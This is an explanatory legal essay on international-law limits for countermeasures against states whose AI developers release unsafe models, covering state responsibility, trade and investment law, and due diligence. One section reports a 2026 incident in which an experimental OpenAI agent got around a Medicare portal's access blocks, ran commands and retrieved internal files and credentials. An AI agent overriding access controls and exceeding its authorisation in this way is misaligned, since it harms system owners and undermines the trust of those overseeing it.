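# Legal limits on state countermeasures against foreign AI developers over unsafe releases

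## What countermeasures are and why they are directed at states, not companies

In international law, a countermeasure is a breach that the law excuses because a state commits it to get another state to stop or repair an earlier breach. It never involves armed force. For example, if a state seizes a neighbour's cargo ship without legal grounds, the neighbour may lawfully stop honouring a trade agreement between them until the ship is released, provided it meets certain conditions.

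An AI system that a company develops in one country, the home state, can harm people in another, the affected state. The affected state may then want to retaliate, or to pressure the home state until the developer has to withdraw the system. The law allows this within limits, usually on condition that the affected state first demands compliance, gives notice and offers to negotiate. No government appears to have invoked countermeasures over an AI release so far, so applying the rules to a release means extending general law to a new case.

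### Custom, the Commission and the Articles

*Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (Dias, 2024), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, describes the enforcement of international law as decentralised: the UN Security Council can act to protect international peace, but otherwise each state has to defend its own rights by lawful means. Most of the rules on how it may do so belong to customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. Proving a customary rule requires evidence of a general practice and evidence that states regard it as a legal right or duty. This evidence can come from diplomatic protests, executive orders, official legal opinions and national court decisions.

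The usual written guide to this part of customary international law is the Articles on State Responsibility (the Articles), which the International Law Commission completed in 2001. The Commission is a body of 34 experts that the UN General Assembly set up to codify and develop international law. The Articles are not a treaty, but they carry weight because courts and governments use them. The International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states, relied on a draft in 1997.

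Dias finds that most governments that commented on the drafts accepted the right to take countermeasures as part of customary international law. Some developing countries objected in the 1990s and early 2000s that countermeasures were archaic and favoured strong states over weak ones, but Dias reads nearly all of these as objections of policy rather than law. Governments agreed much less about the conditions for taking countermeasures. The United States told the Commission that customary law did not support the conditions other than necessity and proportionality.

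### The wrong that has to come first

A countermeasure is a response to an internationally wrongful act. An act is internationally wrongful if it is attributable to a state and breaches an obligation that binds that state. Conduct is attributable to a state when the law treats it as the state's own, as it does with the acts of a ministry or an army.

Dias illustrates both elements with the ransomware attacks on Costa Rica in 2022. Two criminal groups based in Russia paralysed the tax and customs systems, cut health workers off from patient records and demanded $25 million. If the attacks were attributable to a state, that state probably violated the rule against intervention in another country's affairs. If the groups acted alone, a state with influence over them might still be responsible for its own failure to prevent the attacks.

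The conduct of a private AI developer, like that of a criminal group acting alone, is not normally attributed to its home state. The home state can still commit a wrong of its own by neglecting due diligence, the duty to take reasonable steps to stop activities under its jurisdiction from seriously harming other states. If it does, it becomes the responsible state, and a state whose own legal right it has breached becomes an injured state, which may take countermeasures against it. Without such a wrong, an affected state has no right to take countermeasures, however serious the damage.

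The affected state has to judge for itself whether another state has committed a wrong, and it bears the risk of error. The test in the Commission's commentary to its chapter on *Countermeasures* is objective, so a state that misjudges acts "at its peril" and may be responsible for its own breach. Honest belief is not enough, although Dias notes suggestions that good faith might count in mitigation. The test is hard to meet for an AI release, because the affected state would have to assess from outside, and perhaps within days, how well another government supervised a company.

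### What the excuse covers

Article 22 of the Articles provides the excuse. According to the commentary in the United Nations' *Article 22. Countermeasures in respect of an internationally wrongful act*, the obligation that the injured state is breaking stays in force. The breach is not wrongful while the conditions for a countermeasure are met, but it becomes wrongful again as soon as they are not.

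Under Article 49, an injured state may take countermeasures only to induce the responsible state to stop the wrong, if it is still going on, and to make reparation for it. Punishment is not a permitted aim. According to the commentary in *Countermeasures*, it follows that a countermeasure must be temporary, its effects should be reversible as far as possible, and it must end once it has achieved its purpose. It must also be proportionate and may not affect certain basic obligations, including the ban on the use of force and the inviolability of diplomats.

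A state with a real grievance still acts unlawfully if its countermeasure is disproportionate. Hungary had abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the river on its own territory. In the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case of 1997, the International Court of Justice accepted that countermeasures could in principle justify unlawful conduct, but held that the diversion was unlawful because it was disproportionate.

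The injured state need not suspend the same kind of obligation that was breached. This matters for AI because an affected state will seldom owe the home state any obligation about AI models that it could suspend. It can suspend a commitment on trade or aviation instead. According to the commentary, however, a countermeasure is more likely to be judged necessary and proportionate if it concerns the same obligation as the original breach or a closely related one.

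### Other ways to respond

Governments have several other lawful responses to foreign conduct, and news reports often call any of them "sanctions".

| Response | What the state does | Everyday example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Countermeasure | Breaks an obligation to the responsible state for the time being | Suspends landing rights that an air treaty guarantees |
| Retorsion | Acts in an unfriendly way but breaks no obligation | Ends a voluntary aid programme |
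| UN sanctions | Carries out measures that the Security Council has decided on | Stops arms sales under a Council embargo |
| Treaty suspension | Stops applying a treaty after the other party's material breach of it | Suspends a fishing agreement when its partner ignores the catch limits |
| Self-defence | Uses force against an armed attack | Shoots down bombers on their way to its cities |

Whether a measure is retorsion or a countermeasure depends on what the acting state has promised. A ban on exporting machine parts is retorsion unless an agreement guarantees that trade, in which case the ban is a breach and needs an excuse. The state's motive makes no difference. According to the commentary in *Countermeasures*, retorsion falls outside the Articles even when a state uses it to respond to a wrong.

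Treaty suspension is easy to confuse with a countermeasure because a state stops performing its obligations in both cases. Suspension for material breach follows Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties and changes what the parties owe each other. A countermeasure leaves the treaty binding and temporarily excuses non-performance, and the treaty does not have to be the one the other state broke.

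Governments rarely say which of these they are using, and Dias points out that outsiders often cannot tell. One exception is the European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that expressly relies on countermeasures against states that use unlawful economic pressure.

### The target is the state, though a company may pay

Article 49 permits countermeasures "only" against the responsible state, and its commentary applies "only" to both their target and their purpose. This is because an injured state takes a countermeasure by withholding something it owes to another state, and it ordinarily owes a foreign AI developer nothing under international law that it could withhold. To fine the company or prosecute its staff, it turns to its own domestic law.

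The company may still bear most of the losses. Paragraph 5 of the commentary to Article 49 gives the example of a suspended trade agreement that causes firms to lose business or even go bankrupt, and describes such losses as indirect effects that a state cannot entirely avoid. Firms with no individual rights in the matter have no complaint in international law. By the same reasoning, an affected state could suspend a digital trade agreement with the home state, knowing that the developer would lose its customers in the affected state. The affected state would have to aim the measure at changing the home state's conduct, and the developer's losses would count in assessing proportionality.

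Third states have stronger protection. In the *Cysne* award of 1930, which the United Nations compilation quotes, an arbitral tribunal held that reprisals (the older term for countermeasures) are permissible only against the provoking state, and it refused to excuse Germany's acts against Portugal. An AI model may run in a data centre in a third country. If the affected state disabled that data centre and so violated the third country's rights, the home state's wrong would be no defence against the third country's claim.

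It is less clear whether a state may disable the developer's machines at all, even inside the home state. Article 49 refers to measures to "induce" compliance, which suggests pressure on a government rather than self-help against a server. Dias argues that the word can cover direct action, such as a remote operation against the computers behind a cyberattack, because such action is sometimes the only way to secure compliance. That reading seems fair, since "induce" is a loose verb. The company would still not be the legal target, because the excuse would cover only the affected state's breach of its obligation to the home state.

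Some companies hold their own rights under international law, and in those cases the rule about indirect losses does not settle the matter. Mexico imposed a tax on soft drinks that hurt American-owned businesses, and defended it before arbitrators as a countermeasure against the United States. In 2007 the tribunal in *Archer Daniels Midland* accepted that countermeasures could be a valid defence to a claim under the investment chapter of the North American Free Trade Agreement, if Mexico proved every condition. A year later the tribunal in *Corn Products* disagreed. It held that the agreement gave investors substantive rights separate from those of their government, so a measure against the United States could not take those rights away. As a second ground, it found that Mexico had not established a prior American breach, and that the tribunal had no jurisdiction to rule on one because the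 United States was not a party to the case.

An AI developer with an investment in the affected state might rely on *Corn Products* if a treaty protects that investment in similar terms. The affected state could then have a valid defence against the home state and still owe the company compensation. Because the two tribunals disagreed, a careful government would check its investment treaties before choosing which obligations to suspend.

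### The Medicare incident of 2026

An AI system in one country can intrude on the government of another, as happened in June 2026. On 18 June (early morning on 19 June in Australia), an AI agent from the American company OpenAI entered non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports the incident, drawing on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

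The agent's task was to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent got around the blocks. According to OpenAI's later account, reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model ran commands on the system, wrote files and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, but no individual patient records. OpenAI had first told Australia that its review found no evidence of access to credentials. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

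OpenAI found the intrusion in August while reviewing old training and evaluation runs. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) gives the date as 11 August, and the tabled documents show that the company's security team had recorded it by 12 August. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff at the agency responsible for Medicare noticed the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about it a week later. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reported that he took his complaint to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The government also began considering whether the intrusion broke Australian law.

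The incident was not a release, because the model was experimental and internal, OpenAI did not intend it for the public, and it ran without the full safeguards of the company's products. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the access occurred "during internal training and evaluation". A private company's test is also not, by itself, an act of the United States. To take a countermeasure, Australia would have needed to show a separate wrong by the United States, such as a failure of due diligence. The incident is more useful as evidence that a state may learn of an intrusion months late, and only because the developer reports it.

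### Three hypothetical releases

Public releases raise problems that the Medicare incident did not, and three invented cases separate them.

In the hosted case, a developer offers a model through its own servers, and criminals use it every day to launch new attacks on hospital systems in the affected state. The developer can switch the model off, so if the home state made it do so, this source of harm would stop.

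In the open-weight case, a developer publishes the parameters of a model that can guide an unskilled person through an attack on a city's water supply. Parameters are the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. Within hours, people in many countries have copies. Neither the developer nor its home state can recall them, so pressure on the home state will not bring them back.

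In the announced case, a developer says it will release a model in ten days. The affected state has good evidence that the model would cause grave harm on its territory, and the home state has not acted. There is still time to prevent the release, but the harm has not happened yet, and it is uncertain whether the home state has committed any wrong that a countermeasure could respond to.

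## Which responses to a foreign AI release need a legal justification

The duties to demand compliance, give notice and offer to negotiate are conditions for excusing a breach, so they do not arise if the affected state can respond to a release without breaking any obligation to the home state. The affected state may still choose to warn the home state first for diplomatic reasons.

In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and the company took ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks while it changed its privacy notices and controls. The authority was applying data protection law to a company, and Italy was not suspending any obligation to the United States, so it did not need to send the US government a demand.

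To determine whether a response needs a legal justification, a government should first check whether it owes the developer's home state an obligation on the subject. If it does, it should check whether an exception in the same treaty permits the response. If no exception applies, the response needs a justification from general international law, and the government can rely on countermeasures only if the home state has itself broken international law.

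Whether a response needs a legal justification can depend on the developer's home state. In February 2025 Australia banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's products from federal government devices. China had not joined the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement, so that agreement did not require Australia to buy from Chinese suppliers on equal terms. A similar ban on an American supplier could fall under that agreement and Australia's free trade agreement with the United States, and Australia would then have to justify the ban under an exception.

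| Response | Obligation to the home state that it may breach | Does countermeasure procedure apply? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fining the developer or prosecuting its staff | Usually none, if the conduct has a real link to the affected state | No |
| Blocking a hosted service | Commitments on trade in services or on data flows | Only if a commitment covers the service and no exception permits the block |
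| Banning government purchases | A procurement agreement between the two states | Only if the agreement covers the purchase and no exception permits the ban |
| Ordering a model off the market | Commitments on trade in services or goods | Only if the order breaks a commitment and no exception permits it |
| Raising tariffs on the home state's goods | Tariff ceilings and equal treatment under trade law | Yes, if the tariffs break either rule, but trade law may exclude the defence |
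| Suspending a trade or data agreement | The agreement itself | Yes, unless the agreement or treaty law allows the suspension |
| Freezing the home state's assets | State immunity and financial agreements | Usually, though lawyers dispute how far immunity reaches |
| Running a cyber operation on servers in the home state | The ban on enforcing law abroad, the ban on intervention and, on most views, sovereignty | Yes, unless the home state consents or the operation breaches no rule |

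A "yes" in the table means that if the state relies on countermeasures, it must follow the procedure and meet the other conditions for them.

The entry on frozen assets concerns property of the home state, such as central bank reserves. When Western governments froze Russia's reserves in 2022, lawyers disagreed about whether state immunity, which protects a foreign state's property from courts, also prevents a government from freezing that property by decree. According to the commentary in *Countermeasures*, a single freeze may breach several agreements at once, and the proportionality test applies to the measure as a whole. A freeze on the developer's own bank account raises different questions, mainly of domestic law and investment protection.

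Some obligations stay in force whatever procedure the state follows. Under Article 50, countermeasures may not affect fundamental human rights, so a government that blocks a chatbot must justify the effect on the freedom of expression of the chatbot's users under human rights law. Article 50 also keeps in force any dispute settlement procedure that applies between the two states. If a digital trade agreement requires arbitration, the affected state cannot avoid it by calling its measure a countermeasure.

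New treaties could change which responses need a legal justification. Koh and Walton's *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026) calls for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. A treaty on unsafe releases could give an affected state a clearer wrong to respond to, but it might also limit how that state may treat foreign models.

### Acting under domestic law

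International law gives states more freedom to make rules for foreign companies than to enforce them abroad. A state may apply its law to a foreign company that sells on its market, and in many cases to conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. But it may enforce that law only on its own territory, or on another state's with that state's consent. Regulators therefore tend to make compliance a condition of market access.

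The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Such models can perform many kinds of task, and other firms build them into their own products. Most foreign providers must appoint a representative in the Union, but providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

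The providers' duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents under Article 91. If these are not enough to assess compliance, or if it is investigating systemic risks, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, with access to the source code where necessary. Under Article 93 it can ask the provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, to restrict the model's availability, or to withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

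The provider has a right to be heard before the Commission fines it, and the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with it before asking for a withdrawal. The Commission takes these steps with the company under EU law and does not have to accuse the home state of anything, although the steps resemble the notice and negotiation that precede a countermeasure. By contrast, the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument targets foreign governments.

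The Commission's powers work best on hosted models, because the developer can comply by switching off access for European users. For open-weight models, a recall order would bind the developer but would not delete the copies that other people hold. The Act also excludes most research and testing done before a model reaches the market, so it might not cover an experimental agent like the one that entered Australia's Medicare portal.

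Australia plans to introduce its own legislation in 2027 in response to that intrusion. In *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, Jose reported for Reuters on 10 November 2026 that the government had accepted every recommendation of a rapid review. AI companies will have to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning model conduct the developer did not intend. A new regulator will evaluate models and impose penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament in October 2026 that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that notification was still voluntary.

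The review made 18 recommendations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. One was that agencies consider criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance". The review also suggested a separate offence for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct, if the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The government published the recommendations but withheld the full review, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese cited national security as the reason.

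Under the suggested offence, prosecutors would examine the company's precautions and would not have to prove that the United States supervised the company badly. This is a large practical advantage for an affected state, because its courts can order a company with a presence in the country to produce evidence, while a foreign government can refuse to explain how it supervises its developers.

Domestic law is weaker against a company with no presence in the country. Australia's planned standards would apply to frontier AI companies that want to operate there, according to Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). A developer with no staff, assets or customers in Australia would have little to lose by ignoring them. A parliamentary committee's final report, summarised in the Australian law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026),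 addresses part of this problem. The committee wants evaluators inside the laboratories with "employee-like access", and suggests that companies training models offshore could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. Australia would then not have to send its own officials to exercise powers in another country. The committee's 46 recommendations do not themselves change the law.

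Such inspections could still conflict with trade commitments. Several recent digital trade agreements forbid governments from requiring source code as a condition of selling software in their markets. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada has such a rule but lets regulators require the code for a specific investigation or enforcement action. A state that wants routine access to foreign models would need to check how wide the exception is in each of its agreements.

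### Trade rules and their exceptions

Blocking a hosted model mainly restricts trade in services, because users buy access and import no goods. Each member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) has listed the service sectors it opens to foreign suppliers. In a case Antigua brought against the United States over online gambling, the WTO's Appellate Body held in 2005 that a complete ban on remote supply in a listed sector amounted to a quota of zero and broke the commitment. A state that has opened the relevant computer services could face the same complaint if it blocks a foreign chatbot.

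The affected state could then invoke the general exceptions in the services agreement, which permit measures necessary to protect human life or health, or to secure compliance with domestic laws such as those on safety and privacy. The state must not apply these measures in an arbitrarily discriminatory way. In the gambling case, the Appellate Body accepted that the American laws were necessary to protect public morals, but the defence failed because the United States had not shown that its ban on remote betting on horse races also applied to domestic firms. Similarly, a state would have trouble defending a block on a foreign model if it tolerated a domestic one with the same dangerous capability.

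The exceptions do not cover pressure on a foreign government. Azaria (2022), in *Trade Countermeasures for Breaches of International Law Outside the WTO*, discusses Mexico's attempt to justify its soft-drinks tax at the WTO as a measure to secure compliance with "laws or regulations", by which Mexico meant the United States' obligations under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). The Appellate Body held in 2006 that the phrase refers to rules in the domestic legal system of the state invoking the exception. That case concerned goods, but the services agreement uses similar wording. An affected state could therefore rely on the exception to enforce its own AI safety law against a model, but probably not to make the home state supervise its developers.

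Governments can also invoke security exceptions, which let a state take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests. Unless the action concerns arms or nuclear materials, the state must usually take it in time of war or "other emergency in international relations". Russia relied on this exception in 2019 to defend limits on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory. The WTO panel let Russia judge whether the limits were necessary, but decided for itself whether an emergency existed and found that one had existed since 2014. It described an emergency as armed conflict, latent conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic differences are not enough unless they give rise to defence, military or public order interests.

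A second panel applied this test in 2020, after Saudi Arabia had cut all diplomatic and economic ties with Qatar. Saudi measures prevented a Qatari broadcaster from hiring lawyers to enforce its intellectual property rights in Saudi courts, and Saudi authorities declined to prosecute a service that pirated its programmes. The panel accepted that the severed ties were an emergency and that the security exception covered the restriction on lawyers, which followed from the policy of ending contact with Qataris. It found that the exception did not cover the refusal to prosecute, because it saw no plausible connection between tolerating piracy and Saudi security. Saudi Arabia appealed to an Appellate Body that no longer had enough members to hear cases, so the report never became binding.

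The Saudi ruling suggests that a government responding to a foreign AI release would have to connect each measure to the danger. In the hosted case, the state would have an interest in protecting its population from daily attacks on hospitals, and blocking the model would be obviously connected to that interest. A tariff on the home state's wine would be much harder to defend. The government would still have to show an emergency in international relations, and one harmful release might not qualify without a wider crisis between the two states.

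Some governments do not accept that a WTO panel may decide whether a security exception applies. The United States has long argued that each state judges its own security, and it rejected panel findings against its steel and aluminium tariffs in December 2022. Its agreement with Mexico and Canada has a security exception that does not list the circumstances in which a party may act. A state with such a clause in its treaty with the developer's home state will seldom need to justify trade restrictions under that treaty as countermeasures, though WTO rules still apply.

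If no exception fits, the affected state might claim that it is suspending its trade obligations as a countermeasure. Lawyers generally agree that it cannot do so in response to a breach of WTO law, because members must take such disputes through the WTO's own procedure and obtain authorisation before they retaliate. It is less clear whether a member may suspend trade obligations in response to other wrongs, such as a state's failure to exercise due diligence over an AI developer.

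In the soft-drinks case the Appellate Body was hostile to the idea. It reasoned that if Mexico could use the exception to enforce another country's NAFTA obligations, any member could use it to enforce WTO obligations on its own judgement and bypass the dispute procedure. It added that panels would have to rule on treaties that WTO members had not asked them to adjudicate. But Mexico had pleaded an exception rather than a customary countermeasure, so the case did not directly settle the point.

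Azaria argues that states may still use trade countermeasures in response to breaches of law outside the WTO agreements. A treaty displaces a customary right only if it covers the same subject and the parties intended it to replace the custom, and Azaria finds no clear evidence of that intention in the WTO agreements. Security exceptions protect the state that invokes them, while countermeasures press another state to obey the law, so including the exceptions in a treaty does not imply giving up countermeasures. A 1974 dispute offers a limited precedent. West Germany closed its ports to Icelandic fish and told other members of the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, that it was taking a countermeasure. Iceland replied that such arguments could not be made under the GATT, and no other member took a position.

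The WTO agreements cover about 98 per cent of world trade, so a ban on trade countermeasures would remove the main peaceful means of pressure that many states have. But allowing them could make trade unpredictable, because each state would judge for itself whether another had broken the law. Azaria argues that the conditions for countermeasures and review by WTO panels would limit abuse.

Azaria has the stronger textual argument, since silence is weak evidence that more than 160 states gave up a customary right. But a government cannot count on a WTO panel to agree. Saudi Arabia and its allies defended their restrictions on Qatar's aircraft as countermeasures before the International Court of Justice, but Azaria finds no sign that Saudi Arabia raised the same defence at the WTO. An affected state would do better to fit its measure within an exception where it can, or to suspend an obligation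 outside the WTO agreements.

### When the developer is also an investor

Mexico's tax on soft drinks made with sweeteners other than cane sugar also led to claims by American-owned producers of corn syrup. Three tribunals considered Mexico's countermeasures defence, in *Archer Daniels Midland*, *Corn Products* and *Cargill* (2009).

The tribunals disagreed about whom Mexico's obligations protected. The majority in *Archer Daniels Midland* accepted the countermeasures defence in principle because it read the investment chapter's obligations as owed only to other governments, even though investors could enforce them. Mexico still lost because the tribunal found that its tax was not enacted to induce the United States to comply.

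The *Corn Products* tribunal found that investors had rights of their own and distinguished those rights from mere interests, which a countermeasure may lawfully damage. The *Cargill* tribunal also refused to let Mexico use the countermeasures defence, because Mexico owed the chapter's obligations to the investors, who had committed no wrong. It awarded Cargill about $77 million.

Two of the three tribunals therefore ruled the defence out. Arbitral awards do not bind later tribunals, and much depends on the wording of each treaty, but a government should plan on paying compensation. If *Corn Products* and *Cargill* are right, even a perfect demand to the home state makes no difference to the company's claim. The affected state could protect itself better by applying a general safety law fairly to domestic and foreign models, since most investment treaties leave room for such regulation.

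A developer also needs an investment that the treaty protects. A local subsidiary or data centre would probably qualify, but a company that only sells access over the internet from abroad may have no claim.

### Operations on servers abroad

Instead of relying on regulators, an affected state might disable the model by breaking into the developer's servers in the home state. The most obvious obstacle is the limit on enforcement jurisdiction. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice stated that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule permits it. Police who enter a foreign server to carry out a domestic court order are arguably exercising state power there, even if they never leave home. The Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, does not authorise police to delete a model stored in another member state; it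 allows direct access to data there only if the data are public or someone with lawful authority to disclose them consents.

An order against a server on a state's own territory can sometimes have much the same effect. In 2019 French police took over a server in France that controlled the Retadup malware and used it to make the malware delete itself from about 850,000 computers, most of them in Latin America. An affected state could attempt something similar if the harmful model depended on a server within its borders.

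States also disagree about whether sovereignty is itself a rule that a cyber operation can break. Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that it is a principle from which other rules derive, such as the ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs. On that view, a remote operation that involves neither coercion nor force does not breach sovereignty. The US Defense Department's chief lawyer took a similar position in 2020. France holds that unauthorised penetration of its systems by another state may violate its sovereignty, and the African Union's common position of 2024 treats any unauthorised access to another state's digital infrastructure as unlawful. Many other governments treat sovereignty as a rule but require some minimum effect for a breach. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 guide to the law on cyber operations, generally requires physical damage, loss of functionality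 or interference with government functions.

Suppose the affected state quietly makes one hosted model stop responding and harms nothing else. On the British view, this may not breach sovereignty or the ban on intervention, and the state would have to follow countermeasure procedure only if the act broke another rule, such as the limit on enforcement. On the French or African Union view, the intrusion would breach sovereignty and need a legal justification. Most governments that have published a position treat sovereignty as a rule, so a cautious state should assume that it needs a justification.

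The British view also limits how a state can respond to an intrusion. If another state's agents entered its computers without coercion or serious damage, it could not complain of a breach of sovereignty and would need to identify another breach of international law before taking a countermeasure. A government that denies the sovereignty rule when it wants to disable a foreign model would find it awkward to invoke the rule afterwards.

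The home state can remove the problem by consenting to the operation. Police forces often obtain such consent through requests for legal assistance. The developer cannot consent on the home state's behalf, but it can switch off its own hosted model so that no foreign authority has to enter the server. Sabotage that amounts to a use of force cannot be justified as a countermeasure, however much warning the affected state gives.

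## When an unsafe release is a wrong by the home state

To show that an AI release involved the prior wrong that a countermeasure requires, an affected state has to establish four points:

1. The home state itself did something, or failed to do something.
2. A rule that binds the home state required it to behave differently.
3. The home state has already broken that rule.
4. It owed the duty to the state that now wants to respond.

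No international court appears to have ruled on these points in a case about AI, so the argument has to rely on older cases about rebels, mines, smelters and paper mills.

### Whether the developer acted for the state

A state is not responsible for a private act merely because the act took place on its territory. In 1923 attackers in Greece murdered several members of an international commission marking the Greek-Albanian border. Jurists consulted by the League of Nations concluded that a state answers for such a crime only if it failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it or to catch the culprits. The same rule applies to the acts of a private AI developer, subject to a few exceptions in the Articles.

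Article 5 covers companies that exercise governmental authority under domestic law, such as a security firm that runs a prison, but only while they act in that role. In the commentary's example, a railway company with police powers acts for the state when it uses those powers, but not when it sells tickets. Offering a model to the public is much closer to selling tickets. A government licence would make no difference, because the law must specifically authorise the conduct as an exercise of public authority, not just permit it under general regulation. If a government delegated border checks to a company's AI system, the checks would be acts of the state, but the company's public release of the same model would still be private.

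Under Article 8, a company's conduct also counts as the state's if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The threshold is high. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for financing and supporting the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. It did not hold the United States responsible for the contras' own abuses, because there was no proof that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. In 1999, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal preferred a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups, but in 2007 the International Court declined to adopt that test for state responsibility.

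Even state ownership of a company does not by itself make the company's conduct attributable to the state. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal refused to attribute a state-owned oil company's seizure of property to Iran because nobody had proved that Iran used its ownership to direct the seizure. Likewise, a release by a partly state-owned developer would not be attributable to the state unless the government used its shares to bring it about.

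Governments have recently become more involved in releases. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company showed the US government its plans and the model's capabilities before launching GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. At the government's request, it began with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Press accounts describe a stronger official role. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reported that the government had individually approved each of about 20 partners, and Quartz (2026) reported that the Trump administration later approved the broad release. The government had already made Anthropic, another American developer, pull back two models after launch, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off*.

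Even if the press accounts are right, OpenAI's release of Sol was probably not an act of the United States. OpenAI built the model, decided to release it and ran the service, while the government slowed the release. The commentary requires the state's instructions or control to relate to the allegedly wrongful conduct itself. The government arguably directed how OpenAI staged the release, but a slower start would not be the cause of any harm. If a government did order a release, Article 8 would attribute the release to it, but not the attacks that criminals later carried out with the model.

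Article 11 covers conduct that a state adopts as its own after the event. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran was at first responsible only for failing to protect the embassy, not for the seizure itself. The occupation became an act of Iran once Ayatollah Khomeini announced that it would continue in order to put pressure on the United States. General approval is not enough, so a minister who praises a model as a national achievement does not make its release an act of the state. A government that knew of the harm and declared that the model would stay online as a matter of state policy would be closer to the Tehran case.

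A government's own decision about a release is easier to attribute to the state. Under Article 4, the acts of any state organ count as the state's, and the commentary applies this even to informal guidance that officials give to private firms. The rule also covers state and provincial governments within a country. When California's governor vetoed a bill on the safety of frontier AI models in September 2024, the veto was an act of the United States for this purpose, and the federal government could not cite the constitution to deny it.

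Such decisions are wrongful only if they breach an obligation. But official review may help an affected state prove that the home state knew of a danger, because agencies that have tested a model know something about what it can do. A government that reviews no models avoids that knowledge, though it may still be responsible for what it should have known.

### Due diligence and the leading cases

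If a private developer made the release, the affected state has to rely on the home state's own failure to exercise due diligence. Most of the law on this duty comes from four proceedings.

The *Trail Smelter* arbitration concerned a privately owned smelter in Canada whose sulphur dioxide fumes damaged crops and timber in Washington State. The tribunal held in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the case is of serious consequence and there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. By analogy, a state that blamed a foreign model for a wave of fraud would have to show that the model had contributed to it and that the losses were serious.

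In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible without establishing who had laid the mines, because a state may not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The Court found that Albania, which watched the channel closely, must have known of the mines and had failed to warn anyone.

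The Court held that Albania's control over its territory did not by itself prove that it knew about the mines, and did not shift the burden of proof from Britain. But because a victim usually cannot investigate inside another state, the Court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, provided that it left no room for reasonable doubt. An affected state could similarly use published test results, press reports or its own warnings to show what the home state knew about an unsafe AI release. It should be more careful about breaking into the developer's systems for evidence, because the Court also held that Britain violated Albanian sovereignty when it swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent, partly to secure proof.

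The *Pulp Mills* case of 2010 concerned two mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river it shares with Argentina. The International Court of Justice said that due diligence requires a state to adopt appropriate rules, enforce them vigilantly, and exercise administrative control over public and private operators. A home state would therefore fall short if it had a strict AI safety law but did not enforce it. If it seriously examined a model and acted on what it found, it could meet the standard even if the model later caused harm.

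In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, requested by the UN General Assembly, the Court confirmed that the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm covers the climate system. It described the standard of diligence as stringent and said that what the standard requires depends on factors such as current science, international standards and the state's own capabilities. A state may be responsible for failing to regulate the emissions of private companies, in which case the wrong is its failure to regulate rather than the emissions themselves.

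The opinion also weakens a home state's possible defence that models from several countries contributed to the same harm. The Court held that the existence of many contributors does not prevent a finding against any one of them. But the opinion is not binding, and it concerns only the environment.

### Whether the duty extends to AI

In *'Handle with Care'*, a chapter written largely in 2021, Coco and Dias (2024) argue that states must already exercise due diligence over AI. They treat due diligence as a standard of conduct within a "patchwork" of separate duties, including the *Corfu Channel* principle, the duty not to cause transboundary harm, and human rights law. International obligations generally apply regardless of the technology used, so in their view AI needs no special rule. They derive several measures from these duties, including impact assessments, testing, continued oversight,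 human involvement and regulation.

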